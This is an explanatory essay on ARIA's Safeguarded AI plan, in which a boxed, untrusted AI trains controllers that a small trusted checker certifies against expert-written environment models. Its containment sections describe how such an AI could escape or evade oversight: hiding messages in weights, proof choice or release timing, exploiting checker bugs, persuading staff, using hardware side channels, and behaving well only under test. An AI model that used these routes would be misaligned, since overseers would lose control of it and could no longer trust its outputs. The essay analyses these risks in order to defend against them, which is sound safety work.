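# Using boxed AI to train controllers that are proved safe against a mathematical model of their environment

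## The proposal and the argument behind it

Power grids, aircraft and medical devices depend on control programs that repeatedly read sensors and choose actions, sometimes many times a second. Machine learning can produce such programs for systems too complicated for hand-written rules, but it offers little assurance about how they will behave in untested situations. One proposal for providing that assurance is to keep a powerful, untrusted AI system in a secured environment and have it train a narrower control program there. The program may leave only if a small, trusted piece of software confirms a proof that it is safe. The proof is about a mathematical model of the setting where the program will be used, and human experts audit that model first.

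The fullest statement of the idea comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. ARIA opened the machine-learning part to applicants in April 2025. It cancelled the selection later that year, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

### What a good test score leaves open

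Grid operators have to keep transmission lines within their thermal limits, hold voltage in a safe range and balance generation against demand, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When a line disconnects, its power spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them. Operators can often relieve a congested line cheaply by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation, but conventional optimisation struggles with the number of possible arrangements.

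Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained a program to choose these rearrangements on a simulated grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. Each scenario lasts four weeks, divided into 8,064 five-minute steps. Without intervention, the grid survives 10.5% of that time on average. With the best program controlling it, the grid survives 98.43%, or 7,937 steps. The standard deviation across scenarios is 515 steps, and since no scenario can run past 8,064, some must fail far earlier than the average.

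The researchers measured this on about a hundred scenarios kept out of training. A program that fails in 1% of scenarios would still pass a hundred of them with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, and one that fails in 3% would do so about 5% of the time. So passing all hundred would show, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, which a fast simulator may be able to do.

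More runs do not show how the controller would behave in conditions that the scenarios leave out. The calculation assumes that future scenarios resemble the tested ones, and here the test scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios. That collection may not cover a different mix of generators, or an attacker who disconnects lines on purpose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. If human drivers then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the million miles are no longer good evidence that the car is safe.

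A control program from an untrusted AI system could also carry a hidden flaw, and ordinary testing would be a poor way to look for it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model so that it is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing it, and that a system able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that set out the plan, ARIA's programme director Dalrymple (2024) objects on similar grounds to how developers test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. He argues that a test is informative if it uncovers a failure, but that finding none gives little confidence about inputs outside the finite set tested. He wants instead a bound on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which has to come from a proof.

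### Controllers, closed loops and proofs

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action; machine-learning researchers call it a policy. The controller and the system together form a closed loop, in which each responds to the other.

Take a room that should stay at a fixed temperature. Let x be the current deviation from that temperature in degrees, u the heating or cooling that the controller applies during one step, and w a random disturbance, such as a draught, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The deviation at the next step, x', is

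x' = x + u + w.

Let the controller be u = -0.5x, so that it corrects half of the deviation at every step. If the room is 2 degrees too warm, it cools by 1 degree. Substituting this rule into the first equation gives the closed loop:

x' = 0.5x + w.

Safety is a property of this last equation. The rule u = -0.5x is neither safe nor unsafe until we specify the system it controls. This example is small enough to work through by hand, but any grid would be too large.

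Controllers for complicated systems are often neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A network passes its inputs through successive layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. An engineer who reads the weights of a large network learns very little about what it will do.

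In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a controller, the learner acts in an environment (generally a simulated one), receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its weights so as to raise the expected total

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E denotes the average over chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The choice of reward matters a good deal. Zetto and colleagues obtained their 7,937 steps with a plain reward for survival, while a composite reward with several objectives peaked at 4,484. But whatever the reward, the quantity that training raises is an average. Give a controller 1 for surviving a scenario and 0 for failing, and one that blacks out the grid once in 10,000 scenarios scores 0.9999. Training has almost nothing to gain from removing that last failure.

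Formal verification means proving that a program or design meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. A test of the room controller would simulate it from a selection of starting temperatures, whereas a proof would use x' = 0.5x + w to establish a statement about all starting temperatures in some range. Both depend on how good the model is, since a simulator is also a model, but the proof covers every case the model allows, including those that random sampling would almost never produce.

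### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call the general pattern "guaranteed safe AI". They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should overstate the possibilities where feasible. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

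Their formal version makes the parts precise:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. In symbols, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where S, A and O are the states, actions and observations, Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of".
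- A safety specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that nothing unacceptable happens.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range fixed as permissible.

The world model returns a set of probability distributions because modellers do not always know the exact probabilities. If they knew only that the standard deviation of the draughts in the room was between 0.05 and 0.2, the set would contain every distribution that fits, and a guarantee would have to hold for each of them. This is called set-valued uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty.

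The definition is broad. It includes estimates that approach the right answer only as computing power grows without limit, which are much weaker than a finished proof. It also doesn't specify how the AI system is built or whether it is boxed. ARIA's proposal makes a particular choice on each of these points.

### From model to deployment

In the workflow described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for proposals, experts in the application, such as grid engineers, first write an environment model (the "world model" of the definition) and a safety specification, with help from AI systems of roughly human level or below. The specification states formally which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. The model has to agree with current science, predict the effects of interventions and remain open to human audit. In the room example, the model is the equation x'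 = x + u + w together with what is known about w, and a specification would give a temperature range, a period, and a tolerable probability of leaving the range within that period.

A far more capable system then takes over the search. ARIA describes it as unsafe to deploy directly, so it runs as a boxed AI, an untrusted system in a secured environment that only checked outputs may leave. It trains a controller for the task and looks for a certificate, a mathematical object that, if valid, implies that the controller meets the specification in the environment model. A second ARIA call in June, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), compares this arrangement to a "secure production facility" that keeps the frontier AI inside and ships narrower products.

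The controller and its certificate go to the checker, a small trusted program that accepts valid certificates and rejects the rest. In Dalrymple's design, when the checker rejects a certificate, it returns an error message or a counterexample, which is a specific case in which the claimed property fails. The AI system can use this feedback to try again.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and say that a proof-checking program takes a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore scrutinise the checker even if the controller and the proof are too long for anyone to read. The boxed AI does not have to be honest about the proof, because a false certificate fails the check whether the error is accidental or deliberate. But a valid certificate rules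 out only the harms that the specification describes, so a hostile system could still cause others.

Once the checker accepts a controller, operators deploy it and keep comparing incoming data with the environment model, since a mismatch may mean that the proof no longer applies. When safety verification fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations.

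ARIA divided the machine-learning research behind this into four objectives. The first, world-modelling, is to turn human knowledge, with its uncertainties, into a formal model that people can audit and use to define specifications. The second, coherent reasoning, is to draw correct conclusions from that model efficiently, approximating where exact calculation would take too long. The third, safety verification, is to establish that an action or plan meets the specification, and to reject any whose estimated probability of violating it exceeds a threshold. The fourth, policy training, is to produce the backup controllers, as well as controllers that do their task well and have safety guarantees over a finite period.

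### Five premises

The case for the proposal rests on five claims.

1. Operators can hold a boxed AI so that only checked outputs leave. If they cannot, the most dangerous component can affect the world by a route that no certificate covers.
2. Experts can write an adequate environment model and safety specification. A controller that keeps every power line within its limits may still wear out the switches by constant use, if nobody wrote wear into the specification.
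3. Developers can train useful controllers for which certificates exist, and can find the certificates. A controller may be perfectly safe and still have no proof that any search turns up in reasonable time.
4. What the certificate establishes in the model holds closely enough in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts on this point by observing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, though it does not make any given model accurate.
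5. The result is worth using in place of uncertified AI. ARIA set the bar at improvements in both performance and robustness over uncertified baselines, such as a language model that picks one action after another in a loop.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected from sceptics: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that training systems to provably satisfy such specifications would not be economically competitive, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. These correspond fairly closely to the claims about specification, training and usefulness. His list has no separate objection about containment or about how well the model fits the world, although the programme's requirements for security and run-time monitoring plainly address them.

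The claims also differ in how people would discover an error. If no certificate is found, the controller stays in the box and the effort is wasted. If the specification omits a harm or the model omits a way for equipment to fail, the checker still works correctly when it accepts the controller, and people may not notice the error until something goes wrong on the grid.

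## What securely boxed AI means

Boxing an AI system means running it where people control what goes in and what comes out. Researchers also call this containment or confinement. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the idea, describes the function of boxing as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between the AI system and humans. In ARIA's version, the only things that come out are controllers whose certificates the checker has accepted, and the AI system stays in the box even if it behaves well.

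A sandbox for running tests looks similar but has a different purpose. Developers isolate a new model to see what it does before they decide whether to release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a container for this use, in which researchers can test an AI system they do not fully understand and get results they can trust. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The container is needed only until the tests end, whereas ARIA's "production facility" would have to stay secure for as long as it kept producing, and its products would be used in the outside world.

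Protecting model weights against theft is also a separate job, because the threat comes from outside. A thief who copies the weights of a boxed system can run it without the box, so boxing requires this protection too. But a company could guard its weights perfectly and still let the model persuade an employee to do something dangerous.

Boxing also differs from restricting an AI system that is already at work, for example by limiting which files a software assistant may change. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) covers such restrictions for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It assumes the AI might produce any output, and proves that the software layer around the AI enforces its rules for every possible output. Like ARIA, Moon and Varshney distrust the AI and use the word "containment", but their AI keeps choosing actions during operation.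 In ARIA's workflow, the boxed system has finished its part before operators switch the controller on.

### From short answers to proofs

Early work on boxing ran into a conflict between safety and usefulness. The philosopher David Chalmers held that a system from which no information leaks is "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in Yampolskiy, *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Nobody benefits from a system that outputs nothing. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) responded to Chalmers by defining the confinement problem and proposing a protocol for a more secure environment. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from AI while people enjoyed its benefits.

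Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. An answer affects whoever reads it, and a reader who knows less than the oracle may be unable to tell good advice from bad.

One remedy is to keep the answers very short. Babcock and colleagues discuss Yampolskiy's proposal to allow the AI to answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each would let out 20 bits (binary digits) of information, less than three letters of ordinary text. They accept that such a limit would stop the AI from persuading people to release it, but it would also make the AI much less useful, which puts the limit in the class they call heavy containment. Light containment, by contrast,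 burdens developers about as much as using a software library. No one could pass a useful neural network through a 20-bit channel, so ARIA's plan needs some way of letting large outputs through without trusting them.

Yampolskiy's survey describes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that seems at first to rule this out. The proof shows that containment is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every program. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether running any given program would harm people. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program produces a program that does harm exactly when the original finishes. The algorithm could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

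But the result concerns arbitrary programs, as the survey notes. ARIA's checker accepts programs that come with a valid certificate and rejects the rest, which will include many safe ones, so it does not have to sort all programs into safe and unsafe. The boxed system has to produce the certificate.

### Why the finder need not be trusted

The number 54,173,879 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them with pencil and paper might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would have to try almost 900 primes. Someone who is told the factors are 6,841 and 7,919 can check this in a minute or two by multiplying them. The gap grows with the size of the number. For a suitably chosen number of 600 digits, no publicly known method finds the factors on ordinary computers in any practical time, but a laptop can multiply them almost instantly.

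Anyone can check a proposed factorization of a number by multiplying the factors, even if they came from a hostile stranger or a program that nobody understands. The case for boxed AI applies the same reasoning to controllers. People who have checked the proof for a controller need not rely on the system that found them both, however much ability that took.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes this the basis of a general programme for controlling AI, and argues that AI-assisted formal verification will soon make it feasible. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a process for ordinary software in which a person writes down what the program must do, the AI writes both the program and a proof that it does this, and the person needs only a small proof checker.

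However, factorisation has three advantages that a power grid controller lacks: everyone agrees on what multiplication is, checking that two numbers multiply to 54,173,879 covers everything that matters, and there is only one right answer.

### What the checker relies on

The argument shifts trust to the checker and its axioms, the statements it takes as given, which include the environment model. If the axioms contradict one another, ordinary logic allows a proof of anything. Suppose a grid model includes the assumption that a battery's charge never drops below 20%, but another part of the model implies that it drops to 15% on a cold night. A correctly working checker would then accept a proof that a controller is safe and also a proof that it is not. ARIA recognised this problem and suggested in its April call that the research on coherent reasoning may have to ensure that the model is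 self-consistent.

A bug in the checker is also worse here than in most software. If training rewards the boxed system for getting certificates accepted, the system will tend to find malformed proofs that the checker wrongly accepts, whether or not it has any hostile aim. An honest mathematician would rarely come across such a proof. ARIA's call mentions a formally verified proof checker, which would help a good deal. The compiler and processor would still need to be correct, as would the handling of rounding errors in any numerical software that the proof depends on.

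The certificate also has to cover whatever leaves the box. If the room controller is treated as a mathematical function from temperatures to heating, a proof about that function covers the heating it orders, but not a program that computes the same function and also opens a network connection. The operators could close this gap by letting out only a table of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and doing the computation with their own trusted software. They would still depend on a specification that covers every physical effect they care about. Moon and Varshney's guarantee has a comparable limit, since it applies only to properties expressible in terms of the modelled events at the boundary.

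### The choice among valid solutions

Even with a perfect checker, the boxed system usually has a choice of which valid solution to offer. The room controller shows how large this choice can be. Let the rule be u = -kx, where k is the fraction of the deviation that the controller corrects at each step. The closed loop becomes

x' = (1 - k)x + w,

and, with draughts of standard deviation 0.1, the variance of the temperature settles at

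V = 0.01 / (1 - (1 - k)²).

Suppose the specification requires a long-run standard deviation of at most 0.125 degrees. Every k from 0.4 to 1.6 meets it. If the controller's file gives k to three decimal places, there are 1,201 acceptable values, and picking one of them can convey log₂ 1,201, or about 10 bits. That is about half of what the ten multiple-choice questions allowed, even though k is the only number in the controller.

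A neural network has far more room for a hidden message. If the last binary digit of each weight doesn't affect the certificate, a network with a million weights can carry a million bits, enough for about 125,000 characters of text. Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called steganography, and the boxed system could use it to pass instructions to a person or another AI system outside. The system could also exploit its choice of controller without hiding a message. For example, it might choose a controller that keeps a grid's lines within their limits but leaves the grid dependent on a single substation, if the experts hadn't thought to exclude that.

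ARIA's April call describes the boxed system as producing proof certificates of the "correctness and uniqueness" of its solution. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, gives the reasoning in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the checker has proof that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the boxed system has at most one bit of influence, because it can only choose whether to give the answer.

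Factorisation is again a clear example. Multiplying 6,841 by 7,919 shows that the answer is correct. Showing that both are prime, which is also quick, proves that no other pair works, apart from 1 and the number itself. If the smaller factor must come first, the solver has no choice about which answer to give.

For the room, the experts can get a unique controller by asking for the best one instead of one that is good enough. The variance V is smallest only when k = 1. But this controller works the heating about 1.7 times as hard as the original k = 0.5, because it acts to correct the whole deviation at every step. If heating costs money, the experts have to include that cost in the objective and decide how much a degree of comfort is worth. To guarantee uniqueness, they therefore have to state their preferences completely and precisely enough to break every tie, in addition to setting a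 safety limit.

Neural networks with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the file but not the output. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, so the choice of order alone can carry about 525 bits. Trusted software can remove this freedom by sorting the units according to a fixed rule before it releases the network. Differences in behaviour are much harder to remove, because that would require proving that the network is the unique best, which means ruling out every other network. For large networks, it is often infeasible to prove even that a given network is good enough.

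The certificate needs the same care as the controller, because a true statement generally has many proofs and the boxed system could hide a message in its choice of proof. The operators can delete the proof once the checker has accepted it, but then outsiders can't check it for themselves. The operators also have to hide rejected attempts from anyone who might act on them, and release accepted controllers on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries no signal.

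When requiring a unique solution is too strict, Ammann suggests setting an upper bound on the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures, in bits, how open the choice is. It is log₂ N for N equally likely solutions and zero for a single solution. If someone can prove a bound of 20 bits, it would restore the safety of the multiple-choice oracle while letting out a whole controller. The bits still add up over time, because even when every problem has a unique solution, a facility that solves 1,000 of them gives the boxed system up to 1,000 decisions about whether to answer. A refusal can itself do damage if a hospital or a grid is waiting for a new controller.

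A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow proofs of soundness and uniqueness. The fraction is probably small if strict uniqueness is required. Bounded choice might extend to much more of this work, but a researcher would have to demonstrate that on a controller of realistic size.

### People and hardware around the box

All of this assumes that the AI can get out only through the checked output, but it could also persuade the staff to release it. In one experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release him, even though they had money at stake. Babcock and colleagues report that others later repeated the result. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the experiment may have helped to convince the early AI safety community that containment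 was a dead end.

The experiment is weaker evidence against ARIA's plan than against an oracle, because Yudkowsky needed a conversation and the plan doesn't require the most capable system to converse with anyone. Separate, weaker assistants help the experts write the model. Still, engineers have to read logs to repair the facility and find out why training has failed. Babcock and colleagues advise great care even with log files once a system is intelligent enough.

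A boxed AI could also get out through hardware. An air gap, which is a physical disconnection from outside networks, removes the most obvious route. But developers sometimes create connections to get around a technical problem, and a computer gives off radio signals that depend on what it is computing. An air gap also doesn't protect anything inside the box. If the boxed system could alter the checker, or the copy of the environment model that the checker reads, its certificates couldn't be trusted. The checker should therefore run on separate machines, with a copy of the model that the experts control.

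Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) found in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had shown a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand a superhuman intelligence. To keep one flaw from opening the whole box, they recommended combining several dissimilar barriers with intrusion detection. They regarded containment as a tool for developing better-behaved systems, not as a long-term solution, whereas ARIA's plan relies on it much more heavily.

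Formal verification can provide a stronger barrier. Ammann points to seL4, an operating-system core with a full formal proof of correctness, and expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce. Verified software could remove many of the bugs that Babcock and colleagues counted, but its proofs assume that the hardware behaves as described, which is not always true. Researchers have corrupted a computer's memory just by running a particular pattern of computation on it.

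Ammann also limits the claim to AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles from inside a computer. This excludes the most exotic escape routes, but operators still have to know when a system has passed the limit, which is difficult.

In 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic (in a July disclosure) both reported that their AI agents had reached outside organisations' systems during tests meant to be contained. These tests measured hacking ability, and a facility for training grid controllers could do without much of the equipment such tests need. But two leading developers did not reliably achieve the isolation they intended, and premise 1 requires stricter isolation than theirs, maintained for years.

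### A method that works for any specification

ARIA also wanted a secure facility because people could misuse the research, even if the boxed system always followed instructions. A method for producing controllers that provably meet a specification also works for harmful specifications. Someone able to train a controller that keeps every line in a modeled grid within its limits could change the requirement and train one that overloads as many lines as possible. The April call therefore warns of substantial misuse risks if the research succeeds.

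For that reason the June call required an environment secured against leaks of model weights and of concrete algorithmic ideas, which a person can memorise and take elsewhere. As examples of suitable measures, ARIA pointed to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop: amateurs at level 1, professionals who go after easy targets at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, the routine operations of leading state agencies at level 4, and those agencies' highest-priority operations at level 5. A method for taking control of infrastructure would plausibly attract attackers at levels 4 and 5.

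Security helps prevent theft of the method, but someone must also decide who may use it. ARIA planned to give a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation with a diverse board, whose sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about development, deployment and release served humanity as a whole. These would include decisions about publications, commercial licences and access to the models, and another team in the programme would look for weaknesses in how the organisation made them. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. Either could set up an affiliated non-profit, as long as the non-profit had a separate board and legal structure.

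These conditions conflict with the openness that the rest of the plan needs. Outsiders can trust a certified controller only if they can inspect the environment model, the specification and the checker. ARIA intended the tools for writing models and specifications to be open source, while the training method and the boxed system's weights would stay secret. This division is workable in principle, although each controller that leaves the facility reveals something about how the system inside made it. ARIA evidently thought the organisational side was at least as hard as the science, since it allowed applicants up to 10 pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for questions about governance, funding, staffing and security.

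## Models of the environment and safety specifications

The checker takes the environment model and the safety specification as given, so it matters a good deal what they contain and who writes them.

### States, actions and what may follow

An environment model has a state space (the set of situations the system can be in), a set of actions available to the controller, and a rule that determines what can happen next for each state and action. Most models also specify the possible starting states. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a circuit breaker wears out after 10,000 operations, the state must record how many times it has operated as well as whether it is open or closed.

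A Markov decision process, or MDP, states the rule as probabilities. Here is one for a transformer that can be normal, hot or failed:

| State | Action | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full load | Normal 0.95, hot 0.05 |
| Hot | Full load | Hot 0.9, failed 0.1 |
| Hot | Reduced load | Normal 0.99, failed 0.01 |

Suppose the transformer starts in the normal state. A controller that always runs it at full load destroys it within two steps with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A controller that reduces the load whenever the transformer is hot lowers this to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Only the second controller meets a specification that allows at most a 0.001 probability of destruction over two steps.

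Temperatures and voltages vary continuously, so a table can't list every state. A stochastic difference equation computes the next state from the current one, the action and a random disturbance, as x' = x + u + w does for the room. With the heating off (u = 0), the draughts accumulate, and after 100 steps the temperature has drifted with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 degree. A stochastic differential equation describes the same room in continuous time:

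dx = u dt + 0.1 dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous form of accumulated noise. Both equations give the same temperatures at whole steps if the heating is constant within each step and the draughts follow a normal distribution. But a proof about the difference equation covers only those moments. The room could get too hot between two readings and cool down again without violating anything the proof covers.

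A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden jumps. For example, two parallel power lines might each carry 60 megawatts and be able to carry 100 safely. If one disconnects, the other has to carry 120 megawatts and begins to heat up. If it starts at 70 degrees and warms by 2 degrees a minute, and a protective relay disconnects it at 90, the controller has ten minutes to reduce the load. The model needs an equation for the line's temperature under each combination of connected lines, and rules for when the grid jumps from one combination to another.

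### Readable models and trained predictors

Many machine-learning researchers use "world model" for a neural network that has learned to predict what a system's sensors will show next. Such a network may predict well, and it can serve as a simulator. But its assumptions are spread across its weights, so a grid engineer can't look up the ones about an overheated line. In the hybrid model above, the engineer can find the 90-degree limit and object to it.

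Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a learned system generates models that state causes and probabilities explicitly. People test this system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, domain experts audit the causal models completely. At level 4, the models are formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws. At level 5, the guarantee holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

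A sound abstraction is a simpler model that permits everything the detailed one permits. For instance, we could describe the room only as "too cold", "fine" or "too hot". If the real temperature can go from fine to too hot in one step, the simple model must allow that step too. Anything proved safe in the simple model is then safe in the detailed one. The simple model may also permit jumps that never happen, which makes its bounds conservative, meaning valid but more pessimistic than the truth.

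ARIA aimed for levels 2 to 4. This range is wider than its references to human audit suggest, because at level 2 people test the generator without reading everything it produces. ARIA presumably included level 2 because people can't write adequate models by hand for every domain. Engineers can do so for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour. Physics alone wouldn't be enough either. They point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't supply.

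### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a component fails with probability p at each step. The probability that it fails within 100 steps is

1 - (1 - p)^100,

which is about 0.095 for p = 0.001 and 0.26 for p = 0.003. The engineers know that p is one of these two values or something in between, but they don't know which.

A modeller can treat p itself as random. If the two extreme values have equal weight, the chance of failure over the next 100 steps is the average of the chances under each value, about 0.18. This is probabilistic, or Bayesian, uncertainty, and data can change the weights. After the component has survived 1,000 steps, the weight on p = 0.003 falls from 50% to about 12%, and the chance of failure over the next 100 steps falls to about 0.11.

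The other option is to assume only that p lies somewhere in the range, without giving the values weights. This is the set-valued uncertainty in the formal definition. A guarantee then has to hold for every value from 0.001 to 0.003, so the engineers can promise only that the chance of failure is at most 0.26.

The choice can decide whether a controller leaves the box. If the specification allows a failure probability of 0.2, the component passes with the average of 0.18 but fails with the range, which goes up to about 0.26. The average is reasonable if the equal weights come from evidence, for example that half of all such components come from a worse factory. If someone chose the weights only for lack of anything better, the figure of 0.18 has no real support. The average can also mislead about a whole fleet, because it gives 180 failures among 1,000 components that share the same unknown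 p, while the expected number is about 95 if p is 0.001 and about 260 if p is 0.003.

But more cautious assumptions weaken the guarantee. If the engineers allow that p might be as high as 0.01, the guarantee weakens to 0.63, which is hardly useful.

ARIA argues that a modelling language must include set-valued uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities, such as an attacker's possible plans, have no natural probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling all people this way. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the controller against all of them. This keeps the model readable, but somebody has to decide which behaviours to include. If the model lets other drivers steer into a self-driving car at any moment, no controller for the car can be proved safe. Excluding that behaviour is an assumption, and auditors have to judge whether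 it is reasonable.

### Interval and parametric models

An interval MDP replaces each exact probability with a range, so the transformer's chance of overheating might be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. A parametric MDP writes the probabilities as formulas in one or more unknown numbers. The two give the same bound for the component above because a higher p is always worse, but in general their bounds can differ.

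Suppose each day has a gale with probability p and is otherwise calm, independently of other days, and p is between 0.1 and 0.9. A blackout occurs if a gale brings down a line on the first day and calm weather stops the wind farms on the second. A parametric model, which uses the same p for both days, gives the probability of a blackout as p(1 - p), which is at most 0.25. An interval model with a separate range for each day gives up to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it allows p to be 0.9 on the first day and 0.1 on the second. This higher bound is correct if p can change that much from one day to the next, but it is more than three times too high if p is fixed.

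Most methods for parametric models require a finite number of states and actions. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends automated verification to continuous states and actions. The main step is to add the unknown parameter to the state as a quantity that never changes, so that a state becomes a pair such as (working, p = 0.002). The result is an ordinary MDP with a larger state space, and existing kinds of proof apply to it. The paper uses supermartingales (explained in the next section), which are quantities that are not expected to rise from one step to the next.

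Their main example is a random walk. The state s is a number that starts between 2 and 3, the controller adds a push a of between 0 and 0.6 at each step, and the aim is to reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. As long as s is between 0 and 100, the rule is

s' = s + a + u₁ + u₂r,

where r is random between -0.75 and 0.25, and u₁ and u₂ are unknown but fixed. For u₂ = 1 and u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, their program found the controller "always push by 0.6" and a certificate for it. A hand calculation agrees: even with the worst luck, s rises by 0.6 + 0.25 - 0.75 = 0.1 at each step, so it must eventually reach 90.

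In that case one controller works for the whole range of parameters. The definition Mallik and Žikelić use doesn't require this, since it lets the controller's rule depend on the parameter's true value. For example, suppose someone may have wired a heater backwards, so that x' = x + cu, where c is either 1 or -1. A controller that is given c can always correct the temperature, but one that isn't, and has no memory from which to infer c, will make the temperature worse in one of the two cases. The heater would still meet the definition, so operators who can't measure the parameter need the stronger guarantee that one rule works for every value.

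The experiments are also very small. All of them use random walks whose state is a single number, whereas a model of a national grid would have thousands of state variables. The program is meant to sort the possible parameter values into those for which some controller reaches the target with the required probability and those for which none does. In one of the three test cases, neither of the two solvers used could sort 87.5% of the range within 15 minutes.

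### ARIA's common modelling language

A realistic grid model would need most of these tools: differential equations for temperatures, jumps for relays, probabilities for equipment failures and sets for what people might do. It may also have to connect to models from other fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives the example of an epidemic, in which a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Epidemiologists and grid engineers usually write their models in different mathematical languages, so the models can't be combined directly.

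ARIA therefore set out to build a language that would include the existing ones as special cases. Experts would be able to define their own kinds of things in the world, because ARIA expected any fixed list to prove too narrow. The language would be general in the way that differential equations are, which can describe planets or populations. The state space could be infinite, and the rule for what may follow a given state could be any rule that lets one deduce some facts about the system's behaviour from others.

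ARIA kept this part of the programme when it cancelled the machine-learning part. In its thesis of May 2026, ARIA bets on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, and says that it moved the £18 million originally meant for machine learning into its tools. It hopes for a theory like Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which led to modern databases. That is ambitious for a programme due to end in late 2027.

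One difficulty, which ARIA listed among its early research questions, comes from combining the two kinds of uncertainty, probability and free choice. Suppose someone tosses a coin and an opponent names a side. An opponent who chooses before the toss will match it half the time, but one who chooses after seeing the result can match it every time. The order of two independent events makes no difference in a purely probabilistic model, but a model that also contains free choices has to state who knows what at each moment. This makes it harder to join separately written models.

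A more expressive language doesn't make the proofs easier. Mallik and Žikelić's program accepts only models written with polynomials, and it had difficulty even with those.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

For the transformer, a safety specification might require the probability of reaching "failed" within a year to stay below 0.001. A specification like this can be met completely, unlike a reward. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this important because the system then has no reason to keep optimizing once it has met the specification.

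ARIA's first thesis contains a more ambitious example, meant to capture harm to people in general. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, World(AI, ω)) and not Harmed(v, World(nothing, ω)) ) < 1/10,000.

- ω stands for everything left to chance, such as the weather, equipment failures and the course of an illness. The probability P is taken over ω.
- World(AI, ω) is the course of events that the environment model predicts if the AI controller is in charge and chance turns out as ω.
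- World(nothing, ω) is the course of events with the same luck if the controller does nothing.
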